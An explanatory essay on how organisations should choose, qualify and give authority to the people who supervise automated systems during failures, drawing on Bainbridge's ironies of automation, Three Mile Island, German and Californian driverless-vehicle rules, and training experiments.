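# Choosing, Qualifying and Empowering the People Who Supervise Automated Systems When They Fail

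## What a supervisor does when automation fails

Supervisory control means setting goals for an automated system, watching it run and intervening when it fails. Pilots do this for much of a flight, and control-room staff do it in power stations and chemical plants. A supervisor is anyone an organisation assigns to watch an automated system and act when it fails, whether their job title is operator, controller, driver or duty manager. The job is easy to misjudge because most shifts pass without a failure. Choosing supervisors, training them and deciding what they may do without permission all depend on what a failure will demand of them.

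*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which came out of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop, gives an early description of the job. It compares the supervisor of a machine with the manager of a staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report the results in summary. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's part. It repeatedly reads the sensors, works out a correction and moves the valves or the rudder, a cycle engineers call the control loop. The supervisor works through a slower cycle of planning what the computer should do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result to plan better.

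An intervention can be as simple as Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. The division of work is more complicated in a nuclear power plant. Extreme abnormalities trigger the safety systems electronically, and the staff take the follow-up actions. They manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

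Researchers describe the supervisor's position by its distance from the control loop. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, puts a driver with a manual gearbox in city traffic in the loop, because the driver controls the car directly. Someone who sets the timer on a coffee maker and goes to bed is out of the loop. A supervisor is on the loop and has no direct control, but has a duty to step in. In Barshi's example, a person supervising the coffee maker all night would need some sign of the machine's current state, and would have to know the sequence of states well enough to notice a missed step.

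### The five steps of an intervention

*Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) defines error management as detecting, understanding and correcting errors. For staffing, it helps to split correcting into three steps, because different people may do them. That gives five steps in all: notice, diagnose, decide, act and recover.

Noticing means realising that something is wrong, which is harder when the error is small. *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1977 simulator study in which two pilots flew fully automated approaches while the experimenters fed errors into the glide slope or airspeed indicator. The pilots detected large errors sooner than small ones. A study of two pilots is weak evidence, but automatic control makes the problem worse in practice. A controller counteracts any drift in the process, so it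 can hide a developing fault until the fault is too big to compensate for.

Diagnosing means working out what has failed and what state the system is now in, which takes time even for an expert. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly has not had that time to prepare.

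Then the supervisor decides whether to stop the system, override it, let it run or call someone else. The choice depends largely on the consequences of stopping. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends that the system shut itself down, so that the supervisor does not have to decide. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so someone or something has to stabilise it.

Acting often involves a takeover, the moment a person assumes a task the automation was doing. During the recovery that follows, the supervisor brings the system back into service or leaves it safely stopped, and checks that the fault is gone before anyone restarts it. A hurried restart can repeat the failure, so the person who made the emergency stop may not be the right one to approve the restart.

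### Failures that call for different people

A loud stop is a failure in which the system halts and sounds an alarm. For example, a driverless vehicle that cannot continue tries to reach its minimal risk condition, the safest stopped state it can reach by itself. A supervisor does not have to be especially watchful to notice a loud stop. The hard part is diagnosing the fault and restarting the system, and the person who matters most is someone who knows the engineering. Bainbridge thought this was a much better way to fail, writing that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

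In a silent failure, the system keeps running and gives wrong output without an alarm. The supervisor has to know what right output looks like and doubt the machine a little even when it seems to be working well, an attitude Barshi calls "proper paranoia". His example is Korean Air Lines flight 007, which was shot down in 1983 after straying from its route. In his account, the autopilot was working, but the Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode, which holds a compass direction, instead of switching to navigation mode, which follows the planned route. He says a likely part of the cause was that the pilots did not recognise this.

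Some systems stop when they meet a situation they cannot handle and send a request for help. A delivery robot facing a blocked pavement, for example, may wait and signal for a person to choose another route. The supervisor must then judge the scene well and respond quickly, but does not need engineering knowledge or driving skill.

An abrupt return of control leaves far less room for error. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* describes this in partially automated cars, where the automation reaches a limit and suspends itself, and the driver has to switch from watching the car to controlling it. Long, easy and monotonous watching lets the mind wander, so the driver may be attending to neither task at the moment of the handover. There is no time to fetch anyone better qualified, so the person already in the seat must have current manual skill and be paying attention.

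One fault can also hit many systems at once. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a single supervisor with a computer may serve many lower-level control systems. This saves staff as long as problems occur one at a time. Suppose a warehouse runs eighty robots on the same software and a faulty update stops them all. The supervisor, who could have helped any one of them, now has eighty alarms. Someone has to decide which robots to deal with first, who works on what, and whether to shut down the rest of the site. Skill in handling a single robot is poor preparation for those decisions.

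### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known explanation of why supervisors struggle with these failures. She argued that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system by automating whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over from it.

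Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Yet a manual takeover demands more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the plant.

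Knowledge fades in a similar way. People retrieve best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have had the chance to learn those skills.

Monitoring, the other half of the job, also has limits. Bainbridge, drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator write a log does not solve this problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A person also cannot check a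 computer's decisions in real time when the computer is faster and weighs more factors, so the supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

This led to what she called perhaps the final irony: the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Operators of a nearly perfect plant get none of the daily practice that frequent alarms would give them.

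Bainbridge argued from examples in process control and aviation and reported no experiment of her own. Later researchers have tested parts of her argument. They call the central difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. *Human control of AI systems* describes it as a state in which the operator has little or no awareness of the situation and is slow to identify a problem or unable to respond properly. The article cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of an Air France airliner between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. In both cases, the people in charge could not work out what had caused the failure or how to resolve it.

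Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues measured the delay directly in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025). They gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task with 30 conflicts, each a pair of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The automation handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six without warning. For half of the students, it only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged whether to act. For the other half, it moved one of the aircraft to a new altitude itself. The second group took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share they resolved.

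Twelve seconds is a very long time in a moving car, though it may not matter in a process that can wait. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, and 1.40 times less likely for each such rise in fatigue. Greater trust in the automation was associated with better results, which does not fit the simple view that trust makes people careless. An earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses, but this one did not reproduce that result.

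Griffiths and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened people's awareness and their performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in them. That is a good reason not to apply the twelve-second figure to a power station. But the accidents are still evidence, because the people who lost track of their systems were professionals at work.

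### Four conditions for a successful intervention

A supervisor needs competence, authority, information and time. The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to have competence, training and authority.

Competence covers the knowledge and skill that Bainbridge saw fading. Authority is the recognised power to stop, override or restart a system without asking anyone first. The same person does not always have both. According to one school of accident research described in *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, a system where small mishaps can escalate quickly requires centralised authority, but problems in a complex system call for decisions by local people who understand how it works.

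Sheridan and Hennessy wanted a system to give the supervisor all the information appropriate to a particular decision, and no more, in the most understandable form. They also wanted it to alert the supervisor to failures and suggest possible actions, or at least show their likely results. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. She required a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

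An invented case shows how any one of the conditions can fail. A small waterworks uses software to dose chlorine. One night, dirt on the chlorine sensor makes it read too high. The software cuts the dose until the reading returns to its target, no alarm sounds, and under-treated water begins to flow towards the town. The right response is to switch to a fixed manual dose, hold back the water and test a sample by hand.

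- Without competence, the night supervisor sees that the dosing pump has slowed although the flow of water has not changed. She does not know that this combination is a warning, and takes it for a saving in chemicals.
- Without authority, she understands the fault at once, but only the day manager may switch the plant to manual dosing. He is asleep and does not answer his telephone.
- Without information, she knows the plant and may act as she thinks best, but her screen shows the chlorine reading and nothing else. The reading is on target.
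- Without time, she has all the rest. The tank between the dosing point and the mains holds ten minutes' supply, the hand test takes twenty, and the plant has no valve that she can close sooner.

Hiring a better supervisor would help only in the first version. In the others, the employer has to grant the authority, and the engineers have to provide the display and either a bigger tank or an automatic valve.

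### The roles in a response

Several people may share the work of an intervention, and their titles vary by industry. The table lists the roles by what each person does.

| Role | What the person does | Where the role matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the system from day to day and is often its supervisor | Silent failures and abrupt returns of control |
| System engineer | Builds or maintains the system, finds the fault and repairs it | Loud stops, and recovery after any failure |
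| Technical adviser | Knows the system's engineering and advises the person in command, without commanding | Faults that the person in command cannot diagnose alone |
| Remote assistant | Gives a driverless vehicle information or new goals from a distance, but does not drive it | Requests for help |
| Remote driver | Performs part or all of the driving from outside the vehicle | Vehicles that cannot move safely on their own |
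| Incident commander | Has charge of the whole response to an incident | One fault in many systems |
| Accountable manager | Answers for the staffing, training, equipment and powers of the others | Before the failure, and in the inquiry afterwards |

One person can hold more than one of these roles, and on a night shift in a small organisation this is often unavoidable. For example, a system engineer may also serve as technical adviser. But during an incident, an engineer who is busy with a repair cannot easily explain the fault to the incident commander, so the organisation may need a second engineer to do that.

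Remote assistants and remote drivers are easy to confuse because both may sit at similar screens in the same room. A remote assistant may tell a stopped vehicle to take the next street, but the vehicle's software still does the steering and braking. A remote driver steers or brakes the vehicle, so they need a driver's skill and a video link fast enough for driving.

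## Choosing who supervises

A hypothetical company runs 300 driverless delivery vans in one city. The vans carry parcels but no people, all use the same software, and are light enough to drive on an ordinary car licence. When a van meets something it cannot handle, such as unmarked roadworks, it stops and alerts the control room. Remote assistants there can suggest another route or order the van to stop, but nobody drives the vans remotely. If a van breaks down, a recovery crew goes out and drives it back by hand.

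The control room needs a supervisor on every shift, and three employees would like the job. One is a former delivery driver who has worked as a remote assistant for two years. Another is an engineer from the team that maintains the driving software. The third is a depot manager who ran the company's response to a flood and a strike. The company could also put the former driver in command, with the engineer as her technical adviser.

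### The case for each candidate

The former driver knows what an ordinary day looks like. If a van spends eleven minutes on a delivery that normally takes four, she may wonder why, even though no alarm has sounded. She is also already at the desk, so nobody has to fetch her. She is weaker at handling unfamiliar faults, because operators learn from the failures they have met and the procedures in their manuals, and an unusual combination of faults can make the usual procedure wrong.

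The engineer can diagnose a new fault because he knows what the software does with its sensor readings. But he may never have handled a queue of requests while on the phone with a police officer. He may also become absorbed in an interesting fault while other vans wait. Quiet shifts are a poor use of his time, and the company may struggle to keep good engineers in a job that is mostly watching.

The depot manager is good at organising people. When a hundred vans stop at once, someone has to decide which streets to clear first, call in more staff and speak to the city. She can do this without knowing why the vans have stopped, as long as someone tells her what the vans can still do. She is a poor choice to handle a silent failure, because she does not watch the vans and would hear of the problem only after someone else noticed it.

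Putting the former driver in command with the engineer beside her combines practical experience with engineering knowledge. It costs a second salary, and it works only if the engineer can see the same information as the driver and she is willing to listen. The best-known precedent comes from nuclear power.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The automation responded correctly at first. Within about ten seconds, the turbine shut down, a relief valve opened to let pressure out of the reactor's cooling system, and the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. But a reactor core still produces a lot of heat after shutdown and has to stay under water.

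The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open.

About two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically and forced water into the system. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water. That level was rising, and they had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. They therefore switched off one pump and cut back the flow from the other.

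The rising level was misleading because the system as a whole was losing water. As the pressure dropped, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. After more than two hours, a shift supervisor who had just come in worked out where the water was going, and the crew closed a second valve behind the stuck one. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted.

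A commission appointed by President Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators, or those supervising them, had left the emergency cooling on. The commission also found that the necessary knowledge had existed outside the control room. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, wrote a memo about a similar event at another plant, where operators had also cut back the emergency cooling too soon. He wanted the company to send its customers clear instructions, but no new instructions reached the operators in time.

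This is a strong argument for bringing engineering knowledge into the control room, but weaker evidence that an engineer must provide it. The man who recognised the leak was another shift supervisor, and his only advantage over the crew may have been that he was seeing the readings fresh.

### The shift technical advisor

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required each plant to have a shift technical advisor, someone with a degree or equivalent education in engineering or science and special training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The advisor's job was to assess what was happening and advise the shift supervisor. The crew still operated the controls and gave the orders.

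The NRC also required each company's top management to issue a directive making the shift supervisor responsible for the safe operation of the plant and setting out the duties of command. During an accident, the supervisor had to stay in the control room and direct the operators until someone properly took over. The supervisor also had to keep a broad view of the plant, without becoming absorbed in any single operation, and delegate paperwork that interfered with these duties.

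These two changes depend on each other. An advisor can do little for a supervisor who has left the control room to look at a pump, and even a supervisor in full command may misread the plant without an advisor's help. The NRC regarded the advisor partly as a stopgap and allowed for abolishing the post once supervisors were better qualified and control rooms had better displays. In a 1985 policy statement, it let plants combine the advisor and a senior operator in one person who had both the licence and the engineering education, an arrangement it preferred in the long run.

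In a combined post, one person has both the engineering knowledge and practice at the controls. But combining the jobs can also leave the crew without someone whose only job is to think. A senior operator with a degree who is directing three colleagues may have little attention left to ask whether the pressuriser level makes sense. A plant that combines the jobs therefore needs someone else who is free to question the crew's interpretation of the situation.

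The NRC went further in Part 53, its set of rules for new kinds of reactor. The version it published for comment in October 2024 would no longer require a company to have a shift technical advisor, but the company's staffing plan would have to show how the crew would get engineering expertise. The proposal would also create a class of operators for plants whose safety does not depend on human action. These operators would hold a general licence granted by the rule itself, and their employer would train and examine them under a programme approved by the NRC. The NRC would continue to license operators at other plants individually.

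The reasoning behind the proposal is that a plant which can keep its core cool without help gives people more time. A crew with hours to respond can telephone an engineer, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island made its worst mistake within five minutes. The proposal makes sense if the designers are right about how the plant will behave, but if they have missed something, the people on shift may not have enough training to handle the fault.

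### Two laws for driverless vehicles

Germany also pairs engineers with practical staff, but puts the engineer in charge. The rules are in the transport ministry's regulation on driverless vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV; Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022). The vehicle's owner must either act as its technical supervisor or appoint a suitable individual, not a company, to do so. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

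Section 14(1) sets four conditions for technical supervisors. They must have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering. They must also have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle, hold a driving licence of the right class and be reliable. The authorities judge reliability from a certificate of conduct and the person's driving records, and candidates with more than three penalty points are ineligible.

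Under section 14(2), the technical supervisor may use helpers if the owner agrees. Helpers need no degree, but they must have at least three years' professional experience in transport or with motor vehicles. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated faults. Section 14 does not require the technical supervisor to take a yearly test like this, which is odd because an engineer who leaves the daily work to helpers is more likely to lose practical skill.

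California's approach starts from the task a person performs. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, that set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. Some provisions take effect later than others. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the part of the rules on commercial service, applies the same standards to that service as to testing.

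In a January draft of its rules, California DMV (2026) defined the two jobs separately, reserving real-time braking and steering for remote drivers. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed both definitions to match an engineering standard after companies complained that the earlier wording did not.

California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a June legislative hearing, says that remote assistants and "remote operators" both need a valid driving licence. It adds that remote operators must have held a licence for three years, have no points for negligent driving and be licensed for the type of vehicle. These stricter conditions appear to apply only to remote drivers, because "remote operator" was the department's old term for them.

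The briefing is also imprecise about training. Its paragraph on assistants, who by definition do not drive, mentions training and certification for "the assigned remote driving task". The department's announcement makes clear that both groups have training requirements. Both must also be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from the emergency services.

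| | German technical supervisor | German helper | Californian remote driver | Californian remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education or experience | Degree or technician's qualification in a listed field of engineering | Three years' work in transport or with motor vehicles | Driving licence held for three years | None listed in the briefing |
| Training | Manufacturer's course | Manufacturer's course at least once a year, with a practical test on simulated faults | Required | Required |
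| Driving licence | Required, for the vehicle's class | Required only for driving by hand or approving manoeuvres | Required, for the type of vehicle | Required |
| Personal record | Certificate of conduct and no more than three penalty points | None listed in section 14 | No points for negligent driving | None listed in the briefing |

A driving licence is limited evidence of fitness for either Californian job. The department told the Assembly's committee that it accepts foreign licences, so companies may employ remote staff outside the United States. A person who has never driven in San Francisco could therefore advise a van there. Local knowledge matters little when identifying a plastic bag, but it matters more when deciding whether a temporary sign closes the street to deliveries, and the company would have to cover it in training.

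### A named person or a company

Bitkom, an association of more than 2,300 German digital companies, objects to much of the German model. In its February 2026 position paper, *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, it argues that section 14 lumps together tasks that require different qualifications. It says a general academic degree is not enough to show that someone can work safely with a particular driving system. In its view, the degree requirement excludes capable people and heavily burdens companies without making the vehicles measurably safer.

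Part of this complaint is fair. The list of accepted subjects leaves out computer science, although software does the driving. A computer scientist who helped write that software therefore cannot meet the education requirement, although a mechanical engineer who has never written code can. But Bitkom exaggerates when it says that the regulation demands a formal degree for operational support work, because section 14(2) opens that work to experienced people without one. Bitkom gives no data on safety. It also says that Germany's move from testing to regular service has stalled, which leaves little experience for testing the claim.

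The association's other objection is to the requirement that the technical supervisor be a natural person. It would let a company fill the role, with employees carrying out the duties on its behalf, and cites the United Kingdom's planned licensing of fleet operators as a model. This would make large fleets easier to staff, because no individual can be on duty day and night, and a company could move tasks between employees as the fleet grew. Bitkom also wants the fleet operator to carry the main responsibility for daily operation, partly to keep it clear which of the several firms involved is responsible.

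Even if a company pays for the damage after an accident, a named person should be responsible for acting during one. If the duty belongs to a department, each person on shift may assume that a colleague is dealing with the fault. Naming a person also lets the authorities check whether that individual is fit for the job. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr regulation, the owner must report any change of personnel at once. If the owner no longer meets the staffing requirements, the authority must withdraw its approval for the area where the vehicles operate.

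A named person can also become a scapegoat. The regulation offers some protection by requiring the owner to provide suitable rooms and computer systems, but a technical supervisor with too many vehicles could still take the blame for the owner's cost-cutting. The sensible compromise is to make the company liable for the whole operation and name one qualified person for each shift. Bitkom's proposal would allow this, but the German government has not adopted it. The regulation, last amended in May 2026, still requires the technical supervisor to be a natural person.

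In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed something close to that compromise for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The proposed rule, Part 108, would make the company responsible for its flights and require it to fill two posts. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the flights and step in when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, because the agency assumes that the drones largely fly themselves and that nobody steers them by hand.

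Like the division between an accountable manager and an operator, this one separates the person who makes sure the shift is ready from the person who has to notice a drone off course. The weak point is that nobody outside the company examines the flight coordinators. A company that trains and assesses its own coordinators has a reason to pass them, so the regulator has to inspect the training if it does not examine the coordinators itself.

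### Domain experts and oversight experts

All these rules must specify what kind of expertise a supervisor needs. A domain expert knows the work being automated, such as driving, nursing or running a reactor. An oversight expert has learned how automated systems fail and how people misjudge them. Oversight training might cover tracking a system's mode, checking samples of its output and recognising when one trusts it too much.

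Subject experts and people trained in oversight may notice different kinds of error. Suppose a hospital uses software to suggest insulin doses. An experienced diabetes nurse may see that a dose is too high for a patient who has stopped eating. A person trained in oversight but not in nursing would probably miss that, but might notice a pattern across patients, such as the software suggesting the same dose for forty in a row. The nurse would have no reason to suspect this because she sees only her own ward.

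For most systems, it is better to start with a domain expert and add training in oversight. A nurse can learn to check samples and question the software in far less time than an oversight expert would need to learn nursing. Domain knowledge also helps a supervisor notice silent failures, which trigger no alarm.

Domain expertise alone is not enough, however. The pilots of the Korean airliner that strayed off course in 1983 knew how to fly but, according to Barshi, probably did not notice which mode their autopilot was in. At Three Mile Island, the operators' training was part of the problem because it taught them to watch the pressuriser's water level and fear letting it fill. An oversight expert might have asked what else could make the level rise. That is speculation, but someone in a control room should have the job of asking that question.

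The order of preference changes when the automation does something no person has done by hand. For example, there is no experienced practitioner to hire for software that reassigns parcels among 300 vans every few seconds. A good supervisor for it would understand what the results should look like and be able to test them statistically.

### A procedure for choosing

An employer can choose supervisors by working through the failures that would do the most harm and asking who could handle each one. Different failures may call for different people, so a single shift may need more than one kind of supervisor.

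1. **Find out how much time there is.** Estimate how long the system can run, or stand still, before someone gets hurt. If the answer is a few seconds, only an automatic response or a practised person already at the controls will do. If there are several minutes, a supervisor in the control room can diagnose the fault. Only when there is more time than it takes to call someone in can the employer rely on a person who is elsewhere.
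2. **Match the person to the kind of failure.** Silent failures point to the operator who does the work daily, and loud stops to the engineer. Remote assistants can answer requests for help. If one fault stops many systems, a person trained to run incidents should take charge.
3. **Test the access to advice.** If the operator may meet faults that they cannot diagnose, add a technical adviser. The adviser can be on call if they can see the system's data and answer within the time found in step 1. The employer should measure this by calling at night, without warning. If the answer comes too late, the adviser has to be on shift, or the operator has to learn enough engineering to manage without one.
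4. **Check the choice against the law, and write down a name.** The best candidate may lack a qualification that the law requires. Every shift needs a named supervisor, and a named replacement in case that person falls ill.

Response time is the first criterion because it can rule out an otherwise excellent candidate. The best engineer in the company can't help with a problem that must be handled within five minutes if he lives forty minutes away and can't see the data from home.

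### Supervisors for the van fleet

The delivery company applies the procedure to four failures. The most common is a request for help, for example when a van has stopped at roadworks and someone must decide whether it may use the opposite lane. Because the van is stationary, there are usually a few minutes to decide, but far fewer if it is blocking an ambulance. Remote assistants can handle these requests if they have driving experience, knowledge of the city's streets and training on the vans. They don't need an engineering degree.

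Another kind of failure is the loud stop, such as when a steering fault leaves a van at the kerb with its hazard lights on. The recovery crew fetches the van, and the engineer finds the fault. If the van is parked safely, nobody has to hurry, so the engineer can be on call at night.

The company worries more about a silent failure. Suppose a map update marks a bus stop as a loading bay. Every van with a delivery nearby then parks in the bus stop, completes its delivery and reports success. The software raises no alarm, and a software engineer looking at the delivery records would see nothing wrong. The former delivery driver knows the street has no loading bay. She is the best choice for shift supervisor, provided she gets training in oversight and a display that shows where the vans are stopping.

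The last failure is a faulty update that stops 120 vans during the evening rush hour. San Francisco had a real failure on this scale in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the mayor personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to have them removed. The van company plans its response in advance. The former driver orders the remaining vans to stop somewhere safe, because that cannot wait. The depot manager then takes charge as incident commander, and the engineer advises her on whether the vans can move again.

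The former driver therefore supervises the shift, with the engineer as her technical adviser and the depot manager on call for incidents that affect much of the fleet. Since a faulty update is the most likely cause of many vans stopping at once, the engineer works in the control room whenever the company installs an update and can advise from home on other nights. The company hires and trains enough people for each role to cover the remaining shifts.

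In California, the company would have to train its remote assistants, check their driving licences and make sure each can immobilise a van. The former driver and her colleagues should qualify easily. In Germany, section 14(1) would allow the former driver to serve only as a helper, because she has no engineering qualification. The company would have to appoint the engineer as technical supervisor, and he would qualify only if his degree is in one of the listed subjects, which do not include computer science.

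The company could then recruit a state-certified automotive technician who has worked in transport and train that person to run the shift. The technician might be the better long-term choice, with enough engineering knowledge to question how the vans operate and enough practical experience to know how deliveries work. The former driver would stay on as the technician's helper, because only she knows that the street has no loading bay.

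## What the supervisor must know about the system

Germany requires the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle to have an engineering qualification, while California asks remote assistants for a driving licence and training. They disagree partly about what it means to know a system. It can mean knowing the work the system does, the conditions in which it fails, how to respond to known faults, or how its hardware and software work.

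Every supervisor needs to know the work and the system's limits. Anyone who may have to act quickly also needs to know the procedures. Teaching supervisors the system's internal engineering is less important than it seems, provided they can reach someone who knows it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Domain knowledge is the understanding of the work itself that helps a supervisor notice silent failures. Knowledge of limits and modes covers how the system behaves from the outside, including what it may do on its own, what triggers it and how often it is wrong. A limit is a condition in which the system becomes unreliable, and a mode is a setting that changes what the system does with the same input.

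Procedures are the steps for dealing with known faults. Internal engineering covers the design of the parts and the reasons they behave as they do. The van company's supervisor would need something of each:

| Kind of knowledge | Example from the delivery vans | Who has it already |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A police officer's hand signal overrides a green light | The former driver |
| Limits and modes | Low sun can hide a temporary sign from the cameras | The engineer, and remote assistants who have seen it happen |
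| Procedures | What to do when a van stops on a tram line | Whoever has learned and practised the manual |
| Internal engineering | How the software combines camera and radar readings | The engineer |

Procedures cover less of the job as automation improves. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, explain this with a classification by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. People do some tasks by practised skill, without conscious thought. They do others by following learned rules, and when no rule fits, they reason from what they know. Automation takes over most of the skilled movements and many of the rule-based tasks, which leaves the supervisor with the decisions and the unfamiliar problems.

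Psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s got mixed results when they tested the idea that supervisors should learn how the machine works inside so that they can reason about faults that no procedure covers.

### Experiments on theory and rules

In *Diagnosis of Plant Failures from a Control Panel* (1977), Shepherd, Marshall and colleagues compared three ways of training people to find faults from a chemical plant's control panel. One group practised without any explanation of the plant, another learned a simplified theory of how it worked, and a third learned diagnostic rules. Such a rule links a pattern of instrument readings to its likely causes. For example, a high level in a tank with a low flow out of it suggests a failed pump or a valve stuck shut.

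The groups did about equally well on faults they had already practised. On new faults, the people with rules did best, and theory alone gave no clear advantage over practice without explanation.

Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, used a moving process instead of a fixed panel. In their simulator, PLANT, fluid ran through a series of tanks connected by valves. Participants had to keep production going while they diagnosed familiar and unfamiliar failures. All four groups received minimal instructions. One received nothing more, one also learned procedures, one also learned the principles governing the process, and one learned both.

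A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things. Yet the instructions did not affect how much people produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures, although the groups with procedures kept the process steadier.

Morris's (1983) doctoral dissertation, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that the last group also learned how the principles and procedures were related, but even that did not help them with unfamiliar failures. She recommended working on good procedures, using theory sparingly and helping operators to use the knowledge they already have. The result counts against the assumption that a supervisor who can explain the process will control it better, but it does not prove that theory is useless, especially when the people tested have only just learned it.

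A study of a much simpler machine found the opposite. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people, recruited through campus advertisements, to make a light flash using a small control panel. Half learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

The other half learned the same procedures but first received an explanation based on *Star Trek*. According to the training material, the panel fired the starship's "phaser bank". A diagram showed power flowing through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could supply the phasers. Psychologists call this kind of understanding of how a device works a device model.

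People with the device model learned each procedure in an average of 194 seconds, compared with 270 seconds for the rote learners. They used a correct procedure in 80 per cent of the tests, against 67 per cent, and usually worked about a fifth faster. A week later, they took a shortcut in 48 per cent of the cases where one was possible, compared with 16 per cent for the rote learners.

However, the explanation took 19 minutes to learn and saved less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so an employer would recover the time only if people kept using the device.

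The benefit also varied from fault to fault. A week after training, everyone with the model coped when the secondary accumulator alone failed, compared with 63 per cent of the rote learners. But when the phasers failed, only 11 per cent of the model group and 21 per cent of the rote group responded correctly. Most people in both groups switched accumulators, which was pointless because a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so the fault had to lie beyond it.

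The model may even have encouraged one kind of mistake. Failing to press the firing button accounted for 28 per cent of the model group's errors and 5 per cent of the rote group's. These people had wrongly concluded that the device could not work, so they did not try it.

In their second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked people to work out the procedures while thinking aloud. Those with the model reasoned from it and needed almost the minimum time. The others reached similarly correct procedures by trial and error, with far more effort. Trial and error is harmless on a toy control panel, but a supervisor cannot rely on it with a reactor or a passenger aircraft.

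### Pilots and their autopilots

Participants in these experiments were new to the machines. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied professionals in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994). They put 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator and gave them tasks that tested their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that follows the planned route and can control the aircraft's speed and height through the autopilot and automatic throttles.

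The pilots handled routine tasks, but many had trouble in unusual situations that left them little time, such as an abandoned take-off. They lost track of which mode was active or did not know how the automation would behave in it. Researchers call the result an automation surprise, in which the system works as designed but does something its operator did not expect.

These pilots had plenty of domain knowledge and knew the normal procedures, but they lacked knowledge of the system's modes. Sarter and Woods did not compare ways of teaching the modes, so their study does not show which training would close this gap.

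### Why the results differ

Kieras and Bovair proposed that a device model helps only when people can use it to work out what to do, so a shallow model can be enough and a deep one can be useless. Their example was the telephone, which almost everyone can use although few know how the network works.

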